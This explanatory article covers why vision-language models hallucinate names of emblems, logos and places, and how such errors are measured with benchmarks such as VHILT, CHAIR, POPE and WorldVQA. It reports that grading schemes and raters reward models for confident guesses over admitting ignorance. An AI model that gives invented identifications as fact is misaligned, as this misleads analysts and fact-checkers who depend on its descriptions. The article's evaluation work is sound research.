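# Hallucination in vision-language models on unfamiliar symbols and places, and the case for human review

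## What a hallucinated image description is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Technical papers also call it a multimodal large language model. The user gives it a photograph and a request ("describe this", "what is the emblem on the wall?", "where is this street?") and gets back a few sentences. Fact-checkers, content moderators and open-source investigators (who work from publicly available material) can use these answers to sort a large collection of pictures or to get a first idea of what an unfamiliar picture shows.

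Some of the sentences a vision-language model (VLM) writes about an image will be false. A hallucination is a statement in the model's answer that the image contradicts, or a false statement of fact about the image. A VLM produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, so the word "hallucination" is a little misleading because it suggests a malfunction.

### From picture to sentence

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe the usual design of a vision-language model in its simplest form, which has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that records what the patch looks like. A projector, a much smaller network, maps each vector into the vector space the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted patches and the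 user's question as one sequence and writes an answer.

In symbols, the encoder turns an image *x* into patch vectors *V* = *E*(*x*), and the projector turns these into *Z* = *P*(*V*). The probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is then

*p*(*a* | *x*, *q*) = *f*(*a* | [*Z*; emb(*q*)])

where emb(*q*) is the question in vector form, the square brackets join the two sequences end to end, and *f* is the language model. The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model works out which tokens are likely to come next, given the patches, the question and everything it has written so far, and adds one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the design of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, describes the patch vectors as sitting in the language model's context like the vector of any other token.

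Unless a developer has attached a search tool, the model does not check the names it gives against a register of emblems or a gazetteer. It generates the name of a football club by the same calculation it uses to generate the word "green".

In Lee and colleagues' system, the language model is by far the largest part, with 743 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), compared with about 400 million in the encoder and 50 million in the projector. The language model also receives the picture in condensed form. Alibaba's later Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so a small sign at the edge of a photograph may reach the language model as a handful of vectors.

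Qwen3-VL's developers first trained the projector alone and then all three parts together. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 learned natively from mixed text and images, though it still has a vision encoder. A few models have no vision encoder. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Fuyu-8B, which feeds patches of raw pixels through a single linear projection. In all of these models, the last step is a language model writing text.

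Lee and colleagues tested how much their model's answers depended on the picture by asking the same questions with and without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions about images, the model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while random guessing would give 12.2%. On the art questions of a related test, it scored higher without the images (63.3% against 56.7%). They trained only the projector, whereas in most current VLMs the encoder and language model are trained jointly, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for other systems. Still, the result suggests that a fluent answer, or even a correct one, doesn't prove that the model got it from the image.

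### A green shield above a doorway

In an invented photograph, a green shield with a white bird on it hangs above a doorway. A half-legible sign is on the wall, and a hill rises behind the building. An analyst asks a VLM to describe the picture and say where it was taken.

The model correctly describes a green shield with a white bird, a doorway below it and a hill in the background. It also incorrectly reports that the shield is the crest of a famous football club, that the sign shows the club's name, and that the street is in a capital city.

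A claim is the smallest part of a description that one can mark true, false or uncheckable on its own. This answer makes eight claims. The five about the shield, its colour, the bird, the doorway and the hill are true, and the three about the crest, the name on the sign and the city are false. An analyst who wanted to know whose building this was would learn nothing true about that from the answer, even though most of its claims are true.

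The claims also belong to different layers of description:

- **What is visible:** shapes, colours, the position of things, and lettering.
- **What the thing is:** its identity, here the owner of the emblem.
- **What it means or where it is:** the interpretation, here the city.

A model can get the colour of the shield right but its identity wrong, or name the right club but put the street in the wrong city. The sign is harder to classify because its lettering is visible, which makes the false reading an error in the first layer, yet that reading seems to confirm the second. The model may have filled in the missing letters to fit a club it had already chosen.

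This division has a precedent in art history. In 1939 Erwin Panofsky distinguished between recognizing forms and objects, identifying conventional subjects, and interpreting a work's cultural meaning. *IICONGRAPH* (2024), a study of structured data about artworks, gives a tree as an example of the first level and Rome or Thor's Hammer as examples of the second. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) applies the scheme to captions and repeats Panofsky's observation that each level requires more knowledge than the one below. Panofsky's second level includes named places, but for photographs of ordinary streets the place fits better in the third layer, because the model will usually have to infer it from other things it has identified.

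Most tests of VLMs concentrate on the lowest of these levels. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), which expands Panofsky's scheme into five levels, criticizes the standard benchmarks for this. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model interprets emblems.

A real case closely resembles the shield example. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) showed a model a photograph of Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, China, and asked what country the complex was in. The model answered "In Beijing". When asked whether this was Mukden Palace, it said no, it was the Forbidden City. It had named the wrong city because it had misidentified the palace. Both palaces are in China, so it would have been right if it had named a country as asked. In the paper's other example, the model correctly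 identified a pale tussock moth but wrongly said it came from the east coast of North America, when the species is native to Asia and Europe.

### Where researchers draw the line

Definitions of hallucination differ, and how one would mark the shield description depends on which is used. Bai and colleagues start from a distinction in work on text-only models between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or supplied material. They find that research on VLMs is mainly about mismatches between the answer and the picture, which they sort into wrong objects, wrong attributes (colour, number, action) and wrong relations between objects. The false crest fits these categories badly because the object is a shield, it is green, and it hangs above a doorway. A checker using that list could therefore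 pass the description.

For annotators judging 20,000 answers in four languages, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, count content as hallucinated if the image contradicts it or does not support it. This includes factual claims that cannot be verified from the image, so a correct place name is a hallucination if nothing in the picture supports it. For analytic work, it seems better to judge separately whether a claim is true and whether the image supports it. If a model guesses the city correctly without evidence, an analyst needs to know both that the name is right and that the image does not support it.

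They also exempt expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because hedging is desirable in a model. That is a reasonable rule for annotators, but "it looks like the crest of" a certain club puts the same name in the analyst's notes as an unhedged claim would, and the name needs just as much checking.

Their scheme has five labels: invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting and other. The false crest and a green shield described as blue would both be mischaracterizations, so measuring how often a model gets identities wrong requires finer categories.

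### The eight error types of VHILT

Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, offer a more detailed set of types. Their dataset, VHILT, pairs news pictures that the New York Times posted on Twitter between 2011 and 2021 with descriptions by VLMs. Four student annotators saw each picture, the model's description and the newspaper's own text. They marked whether each sentence of the description contained a hallucination and, if so, what type. After 2,000 items, they met and settled on eight types. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82 for whether a hallucination was present and 0.78 for its type (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

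Only three of the eight models credited in the abstract with the 2,000 samples wrote captions: Kosmos-2, MiniGPT-v2 and Sphinx. According to an earlier version of the study, *Visual Hallucination* (Rani, Rawte and colleagues, 2024), the other five answered questions about pictures, and the annotators wrote those questions to provoke errors.

| Type | What goes wrong | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
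| Contextual guessing | The model adds elements unrelated to the subject | Alarming | A building in a scene that has none |
| Identity incongruity | The model takes one person for another | Alarming | Sam Altman of OpenAI becomes Sergey Brin of Google |
| Geographical erratum | The model names the wrong place or landmark | Alarming | A canal in El-Gouna, Egypt, becomes one in Nizwa, Oman |
| Visual illusion | One aspect of the image misleads the model | Mild | A skateboarder becomes a surfer |
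| Gender anomaly | The model gets a person's gender wrong | Mild | A man in a red dress becomes a woman |
| VLM as classifier | The model fails to tell several things apart | Mild | A list of animals includes a giraffe and a tiger that are absent |
| Wrong reading | The model misreads text in the image | Low | "GIRL" on a sonogram becomes "julian" |
| Numeric discrepancy | The model miscounts | Low | Twelve people instead of thirteen |

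The three types at the top matter most for symbols and places. Contextual guessing covers two different kinds of error. In one example, Kosmos-2 adds two people to a picture of a dog in a hoodie. In another, it correctly describes a candlelit vigil but then says the occasion was a New Year's Eve stampede in Mumbai, which the annotators found no basis for. Anyone can spot the extra people, but checking the stampede takes research. If the model had said that supporters gather under the green shield before matches, that would be a contextual guess of the second kind.

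Rawte and colleagues define identity incongruity in terms of people, so applying it to a crest stretches the category, but the mistake is of the same kind. When they ran Kosmos-2 twice on the same photograph of Altman, it identified him first as Sean Parker and then as Brin, so a wrong identification can change between runs. The canal is the clearest example of a geographical erratum. The caption also mentions a small bridge, green trees and a blue sky, but the annotators objected only to the place.

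Under this scheme, the errors about the shield are an identity incongruity (in the stretched sense), a wrong reading and a geographical erratum. The scheme may rank wrong reading too low. Misreading one word on a sonogram may do little damage, but a club's name on a sign is the kind of detail that would persuade a careful person to believe the rest of the description. The ranks are the researchers' own judgment and aren't based on any measurement of harm. They are also slightly inconsistent, since visual illusion is mild in the definitions and alarming in the discussion of results.

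The study works better as a checklist of errors than as a measure of how common each one is. The models date from 2023, the annotators could give each sentence only one label, and the researchers left out error types they considered rare.

### Why a wrong identity costs more than an invented chair

If the model had added a chair beside the doorway, the analyst could look at the photograph, see no chair and delete the sentence. The crest is harder to check because the photograph does show a green shield with a white bird, as the model described. To identify the emblem, the analyst must already know it or find a reliable source for it, and people ask a model about an emblem mostly because they do not know it.

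The analyst then searches for the name, finds pages about the club and its city, and may start comparing the hill with hills around the wrong capital. The false reading of the sign makes this worse because it looks like a second piece of evidence, when it may just repeat the same guess. An invented chair seldom affects later work. An invented rifle can matter when a content moderator has to judge the picture, but the moderator can check for the rifle by looking.

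Leaving the crest unnamed would have caused the analyst much less trouble, because an omission would not have sent anyone to the wrong city. Bai and colleagues note that people judging image descriptions care more about correctness than specificity and hardly notice missing objects.

Invented objects are also becoming rare in descriptions of ordinary scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 pictures, half of them everyday scenes and half film frames showing complicated social situations. The newest had almost stopped missing, misrecognising or inventing objects. The study's instructions helped somewhat, because they asked for a single sentence and told the models to leave out objects that did not explain the scene. This gave the models little occasion to mention incidental objects such as a chair.

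Models still hallucinate on harder material. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,170 questions, many of them from earlier hallucination tests, and separated errors about objects from errors of knowledge, such as made-up details and references. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 22.5% of the object questions and 19.2% of the knowledge questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 27.3% and 24.7%. Rates from such a collection will overstate how often a user sees hallucinations with everyday pictures. The near-perfect results on everyday scenes and film frames, however, come from a set that was not designed to include obscure emblems or unknown streets.

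## Why models guess at what they do not recognise

Vision-language models now describe ordinary scenes almost without error, but they still misname emblems and streets. There is evidence for at least four causes. A model may treat a symbol as a written word, it may confuse an obscure image with a famous lookalike, and its training data may contain very few pictures of the thing. These three causes help to explain which wrong name the model gives. The fourth is the way developers train and grade models, which helps to explain why a model gives a name at all when it does not recognise the image.

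### Symbols that come out as words

The projector maps image patches into the same vector space as words. If a logo often appears with its company's name in training, its vectors may end up close to the vectors for that name. The language model may then mistake a picture of the Nike swoosh for the written word "Nike".

In *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this with images from LogoDet-3K, a public collection of company logos. They sorted the logos into pure symbols, symbols with text, and pure text such as the Coca-Cola wordmark. A model passed on a pure-text logo if it reproduced the lettering exactly, and on a pure symbol if it did not report any text.

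| Model | Pure symbol: no text invented | Symbol with text: no false text | Pure text: exact reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.3% | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 44.4% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 33.9% | 80.1% | 99.5% |

All four models read real letters almost perfectly, but each also reported letters on more than half of the textless logos. Telling a model to extract only text it could visually read did not stop this, and restricting its output to words that a separate text-recognition program had found did not stop it either.

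When Li and colleagues showed the models McDonald's golden arches without any lettering, the models answered "McDonald's" and often described the word as visible. They recognised the brand correctly but reported text that was not there. The percentages for pure symbols therefore do not measure how often a model names the wrong company, and a model that knew every brand could still score zero. But the percentages do give an analyst more reason to suspect that a reading like the club's name on the sign near the green shield only repeats the model's guess.

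Logo colour made no clear difference. Scores were slightly lower for circular logos than for irregular ones (44.9% against 49.0% for o3). Li and colleagues attribute this to the many famous car badges that are round. But they used only 50 to 200 logos per condition, and even with 200 the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

They also distorted the logos in nine ways: blurring, sharpening, inverting the colours, flipping horizontally, flipping vertically, rotating by 90 degrees, by 180 degrees or by a random angle, and covering parts with black rectangles. Under the first eight, o3, Gemini and Qwen3-VL stayed at 97% to 99% and LLaVA at about 91%. With the black rectangles, all four fell to between 51% and 59%. The paper's overall scores seem to exclude the black-rectangle results, since o3's overall score is 97.95% but the plain average of its nine results is 93.7%.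 These figures are for logos with text, where a rectangle may hide letters the model needs, so they only weakly support the further conclusion that no distortion reliably stops a model from inventing text on a symbol.

To find out where the false readings arise, Li and colleagues examined the inside of LLaVA. For each textless logo they averaged the projector's output vectors into one vector *z* and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes:

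*p*(text invented) = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, *b* is a constant, and *w* contains one weight for each dimension of the vector. The dimensions with the largest weights are the best predictors of a false reading, and using more than 32 of them did not improve the prediction. The researchers then set those 32 dimensions to zero in every image vector before it reached the language model. The rate of invented text on pure symbols fell by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on pure-text logos fell by only 3.2 points. As a control, they zeroed 32 random dimensions, which changed the results by less than one point.

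This is good evidence that part of the problem lies in the projector's output. It can't be the whole problem, because a fall of 29.6 points from LLaVA's starting rate of 66% would still leave the model inventing text for more than a third of textless logos. Li and colleagues do not call the result a full causal proof. They ran this experiment only on LLaVA, since OpenAI and Google do not give outsiders access to the internal vectors of o3 and Gemini. The study also concerns company logos, many of which a model will have seen often in training. A model may likewise give an unknown emblem the name of the most similar one it knows, but they did not test that.

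### A famous lookalike crowds out the original

A model can also read a name correctly and attach it to the wrong place. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a geolocation test in which Claude models, without search or any other tool, had to work out where Flickr photographs were taken. One photograph showed the Stags Head, a pub in Cape Town, South Africa. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both fixed on a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 became confused in its reasoning and finally chose Melbourne, Australia. Mythos 5, which did better on the test overall, used other clues in the picture and answered Cape Town.

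Opus 5 seems to have neither settled on the New Zealand pub nor found a better match, and its answer was still in that part of the world. A famous namesake may therefore lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model does not choose that namesake. Anthropic thinks the Mythos models lead because they have better world knowledge and better vision. It chose this example to illustrate that lead, and a single case cannot separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 may have had information about the Cape Town pub, or it may have detected something in the photograph that the other models missed.

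In *HoloGeo*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of error on thousands of images. They call it landmark bias. A model gives too much weight to one conspicuous cue and too little to the rest of the picture, so it is confidently wrong when that cue is ambiguous, copied or misleading. Their examples include Eiffel Tower lookalikes in Las Vegas and in Hangzhou, China, and a statue of the Loch Ness Monster in Newport, United States.

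For each photograph they made one version with the landmark masked and another that showed only the landmark. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B then gave probabilities for possible locations in each version. Let *T* be the true place and *L* the place that the model finds most likely from the landmark alone. The researchers define two measures:

Bias intensity = log *P*(*L* | whole image) − log *P*(*L* | landmark masked)

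Bias harmfulness = [log *P*(*T* | masked) − log *P*(*L* | masked)] − [log *P*(*T* | whole) − log *P*(*L* | whole)]

Suppose a model gives Paris 60% and Las Vegas 10% for the whole picture of the Las Vegas tower, and 6% and 30% once the tower is masked (these numbers are invented). The intensity is log(0.60/0.06), or about 2.3 in natural logarithms, because the tower makes Paris ten times as likely. The harmfulness is about 3.4, because the tower shifts the odds from five to one for Las Vegas to six to one for Paris.

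A landmark can strongly affect a model's prediction without doing harm. The Merlion, a statue that symbolises Singapore, sharply raises the probability the model assigns to Singapore in a photograph taken there, and its harmfulness is negative.

Zhou, Li and colleagues kept 3,000 images on which both measures were positive and named the set LandmarkBias-3K. They also count vegetation, climate and the language on signs as landmarks. The median intensity was 2.37 and the median harmfulness 0.28. If the logarithms are natural, the typical landmark made the place it suggested about eleven times as likely but shifted the odds against the true place by a factor of only 1.3. It usually raised the probability of the true place by nearly as much. Severe cases like the Las Vegas example are not typical, even in a set the researchers selected for this fault.

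On the LandmarkBias-3K images, OpenAI's GPT-4o placed 30.5% within 25 kilometres of the true location. HoloGeo, a model trained to weigh several cues, placed 27.3%, and the small Qwen model it was built from placed 16.8%. Two comparisons weaken the case that misleading landmarks explain these low scores. The small Qwen model scored only 11.5% on YFCC4K, which was not selected for misleading landmarks. HoloGeo's training also raised its score by about as much on two ordinary test sets (12.3 and 10.6 points) as on LandmarkBias-3K (10.4 points), so it may have become better at geolocation in general.

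The masking experiment is more convincing than the scores because it shows that the conspicuous cue itself changed the probabilities. It doesn't show how often this happens in an ordinary collection of photographs, and the researchers did not test any of the leading models of 2026.

### Few pictures of rare things

A model can more easily misidentify a symbol or place as a lookalike when its training data contain little about the real one. Familiarity here means how often a symbol or place is likely to have appeared in those data. Outsiders can rarely count this directly, so they use a proxy such as page views.

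*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) compares Wikipedia page views with the accuracy of two systems, SKIP and RA-CM3, on ViQuAE, a test that asks for facts about something shown only in a picture. Both systems look up information before they answer.

| Monthly Wikipedia page views | SKIP | RA-CM3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 74.3% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54.2% | 52.7% |
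| Fewer than 100 | 41.2% | 40.3% |

Accuracy falls at every step in both systems. The exact figures warrant some caution because the paper is a preprint whose appendix still contains replies to reviewers. Also, page views measure what people read about, which may differ from what they photograph.

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition more directly, with 3,500 questions that mostly ask a model to name what a picture shows. Annotators removed images with labels or watermarks so that a model could not read the answer off the picture. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, answering 47.4% of the questions correctly, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 28.0%.

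The researchers sorted the questions by how many of five leading models answered them correctly. They looked up how common each answer was in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of captioned images, and found that harder questions tended to have rarer answers. Most models did better on brands than on places. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 52.4 on brands and 44.7 on places, on a measure that combines accuracy with how often a model was right when it answered. Brand names also tended to be more common than place names in the vocabulary.

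WorldVQA's scores are low partly because the researchers dropped every question that all five models got right and thinned out the other easy ones. Its ranking is also not fully independent, because Moonshot AI built the test and used its own model, Kimi, to find some of the subjects, while Gemini 3 Pro checked whether the images supported the answers. The link between rarity and difficulty doesn't depend on the ranking, but it is only a correlation.

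Developers may also influence how much a model learns about rare things. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says that the training mix included prominent entities more heavily than obscure ones, to keep coverage broad without overwhelming the training. *From Head to Tail* (2025) counted the nouns and objects in LLaVA's instruction-tuning data and found that the rare ones accounted for most of the failures. That study comes closer to measuring the model's actual exposure to rare things, but it covers objects in general, not named emblems or streets.

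Research on text-only models mostly points the same way. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models are more likely to fabricate information about rarer concepts, and they treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. But the effect varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The share of DeepSeek V3.2's claims that were correct rose from 37% for the least documented group to 48% for the best documented. Llama 4 Scout showed no such trend, but it recalled less than 10% of the facts in every group, which left little room for a difference to appear.

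Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, gave ViQuAE's questions to four VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the thing in the picture for something else. When the researchers put the right name into the question, the models got 84.9% of those cases right, which suggests that in most of them the models had the facts about the subject but had not recognised it.

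In one example, a model is given an aerial view of a campus with brick buildings and a large white domed stadium. It infers that these features suggest a Midwestern university and answers Northern Iowa. The campus is Syracuse University, and anyone who recognises the stadium as the Carrier Dome can identify it.

Min and colleagues tested how much such a clue matters, using questions that a model answered correctly in some attempts and wrongly in others. They inserted text into a failed line of reasoning just before the first wrong name and let the model continue. A distinctive clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, and an extra general description raised it by 2.1. A clue inserted after the wrong name still raised accuracy by 7.2 points.

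So rarity in the training data cannot explain every failure, because a model sometimes misses a thing it can recognise. This result probably carries over poorly to the most obscure subjects, though, because the researchers chose questions that the models could sometimes answer, and the clues were written by another model that had been given the answer. If the crest of a village club hardly appears in the training data, a model may not have learned the club's name at all, and a clue could not help it recall the name.

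### A guess scores better than "I don't know"

A model that does not recognise a crest could still answer that it is a green shield with a white bird and that its owner is unknown. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and grading discourage answers like this. Their argument is about language models in general.

The first is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from text that states them. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that after pretraining alone, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least close to the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of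 birthday questions wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many texts mention it.

The later stages of training ought to teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Guessing therefore scores better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 1%.

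Two models are each shown 100 photographs of emblems (the numbers are again invented). The cautious one recognises 40, names them correctly and declines to name the rest. The other recognises the same 40 and guesses at the remaining 60, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time. It gives 46 correct answers and 54 false ones, and scores 46 points to the cautious model's 40.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. The expected score of a guess is then

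*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points. At 0.75 it costs three (the paper prints two, apparently a slip), and the guessing model in the example would finish on minus 116 while the cautious one kept its 40.

They also checked ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate that response below an answer with some errors.

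Kalai and colleagues mention multimodal input only in passing. The arithmetic of guessing is the same whether or not a question comes with a picture, but the result about pretraining is harder to apply to images. Which club owns which crest is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, but photographs of one crest differ in angle, light and background, so it is unclear what it means for a crest to appear "exactly once". Emblems also follow some conventions that a model could learn, such as the regional use of certain animals.

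Image tests reward guessing. WorldVQA uses accuracy as its main measure and marks an answer wrong if it is less specific than the question requires, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. Accuracy rose from 24.5% with GPT-5.1 to 28.0% with GPT-5.2, mainly because the newer model answered more questions. GPT-5.1 left 16.3% of the questions unanswered and GPT-5.2 only 5.4%, but both were right about 29% of the time when they answered. False answers therefore rose from about 59% of all questions to about 67%. The models' reluctance to decline may come partly from the test's instructions, which called for as much detail as possible and did not offer "I don't know" as an option.

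The same incentive exists in some published training methods for VLMs. Zhou, Li and colleagues trained HoloGeo with a reward of 1 for the right country and city, 0.2 for the right country with the wrong city, and 0 for the wrong country. Adding a city to a correct country could only help the model's score, and a separate reward counted against vague locations. Min and colleagues likewise gave their model 1 for a correct name and 0 for anything else. Both are small research models, so their training isn't evidence of how large companies train theirs.

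Human raters probably add to the pressure that grading puts on models to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, and that models learn from those ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument about grading alongside a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to all others. Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for an unfamiliar photograph.

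A direct experiment on a VLM is missing. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor the WorldVQA researchers trained one model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, so the size of the effect on images remains unknown.

### What larger models and web search change

Larger models appear to help most with rare things. On WorldVQA, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 17.7% and the 235-billion-parameter version scored 23.5%. Size isn't the only factor, since Min and colleagues measured 20.5% on the same test for the newer Qwen3.5 with only 9 billion parameters. The stronger model's success with the Cape Town pub suggests that stronger models are also less likely to mistake something for a famous lookalike, but the evidence is thin.

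Invented text on symbols seems harder to eliminate. The three stronger models in the logo study did better than LLaVA but still failed on more than half of the logos without text. The study dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Search also helps with rare things if the system has something to search for. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on matching a name in a text to the right Wikipedia entry, with a picture as extra context. On a set of rare entities, a system that combined reasoning with retrieval from Wikipedia reached 63.9%, compared with 47.6% for an earlier system. Reasoning alone brought no significant gain on rare entities. Retrieval alone helped on them but lowered accuracy on the full test, so looking things up can also cause errors on questions a model would otherwise have got right.

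Unlike the text in that test, a photograph of an unknown crest doesn't supply a name. If the model makes up a club and searches for it, the results will be about that club. Similarly, a search for "Stags Head" may bring up the famous pub first. Some subjects are not in the source at all, and *Salient Knowledge Pathways* attributes 26% of the failures it examined to entities missing from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

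Making a model larger or letting it search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also covers models that search, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search finds no answer. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model on WorldVQA, left 0.6% of the questions unanswered and got 52% wrong.

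## How to build a test set and score descriptions

Published error rates are based on other people's photographs, so an analyst who works with village crests or back streets will usually need their own small test with verified answers. Two measures of object hallucination, CHAIR and POPE, have shaped most later tests.

### CHAIR and POPE

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

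CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

In one of their examples, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects in the caption was invented, so its CHAIR_i was 0.33. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles captions written by people, while a caption without the bench scored only 0.54. On the main test set, the share of captions containing an invented object ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% across models.

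A program can calculate CHAIR because the metric covers only 80 kinds of everyday object, the ones labelled in a public photograph collection called MSCOCO (or just COCO). The program uses a list of synonyms to count "player" as a person.

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that the score depends heavily on the wording of the request. LLaVA's CHAIR_i was 10.5% when they asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description". LLaVA did better than another model, MultiModal-GPT, with the first wording and slightly worse with the second.

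Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the picture. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. InstructBLIP, the best model they tested, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly when the absent objects were random, 81.4% when they were common, and 74.4% when they were ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

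The evidence that POPE is much less sensitive to wording is weak. Four phrasings gave LLaVA scores between 66.7 and 68.7 on F1, which combines how often a "yes" is right with how many of the present objects the model finds. But LLaVA said yes to at least 95% of the questions, and a model that always says yes scores 66.7 with any phrasing. A better argument for POPE is that models' answers to its questions match their captions. InstructBLIP said "no" to 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions.

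Researchers still use both CHAIR and POPE. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR to count invented objects, and *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a faster way for models to examine images, uses POPE. But POPE's answer key contains errors. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated POPE's images and found that the corrected labels changed the ranking of models. *SpecLook* reports 234 answers that are wrong under the original key. Under the corrected key, 137 of these are right and another 41 belong to questions dropped as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors.

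### What a list of everyday objects leaves out

The false description of the green shield would do well on both measures. The bird is the only thing it mentions that is on the list of 80 objects. If the annotators had labelled the bird, CHAIR would count no invented objects. POPE could include questions about whether the picture contains a bird or a car, but it has none about whose crest this is or which village the street is in.

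Analysts mostly ask open questions, so the test set should use them too. A yes-or-no question such as "Is this the crest of that club?" supplies the name the analyst is trying to find, and a guess would be right half the time. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, wrote the same questions in both forms. OpenAI's GPT-4V answered 38.3% of the open questions correctly and 61.1% of the yes-or-no versions. MiniGPT-v2 scored 7.5% on the open questions and 51.3% on the yes-or-no versions, which is about what guessing would give.

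*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) uses open questions meant to elicit made-up answers. Some have a false premise, such as asking whether a man's earrings are gold or silver when he wears none. Others lack the necessary context, such as "What is the name of this city?" for a picture that does not show the name, where the right response is that the name is unclear. The rest ask about details that are hard to see. On the questions without enough context, human graders marked 91.0% of answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correct, compared with 2.5% of LLaVA's.

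The fuzzing study by Zhou, Song and colleagues changes the test while it runs. In fuzzing, a software-testing method, a program automatically alters an input and checks for failures. The study's program adds irrelevant text, a false lead that the question then denies, or a mention of an expert. It can also put stickers and logos around the image, or supply several degraded copies of it. The correct answer stays the same, and the program learns which alterations produce the most hallucinations.

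Under this treatment, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2%, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 29.8% to 36.5%. The conditions were deliberately difficult, since the program searches for harmful alterations and the average prompt became about 17 times as long. Still, the increases suggest that a score on clean questions is too optimistic for a model that will also receive long case notes or a colleague's mistaken theory.

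The fuzzing study also includes questions a model should refuse, such as one asking for the last digit of pi. Before any fuzzing, GPT-5 failed on 68.5% of them, Gemini 3 Pro on 86.5% and several open models on all of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better on HaloQuest, with 91%, but the two tests use different questions and marking rules, so this doesn't mean Gemini got worse. The gap shows that a score for admitting ignorance depends greatly on which unanswerable questions the test contains.

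Neither test has enough crests or streets to replace one built from the analyst's own kind of material.

### Choosing photographs and recording answers

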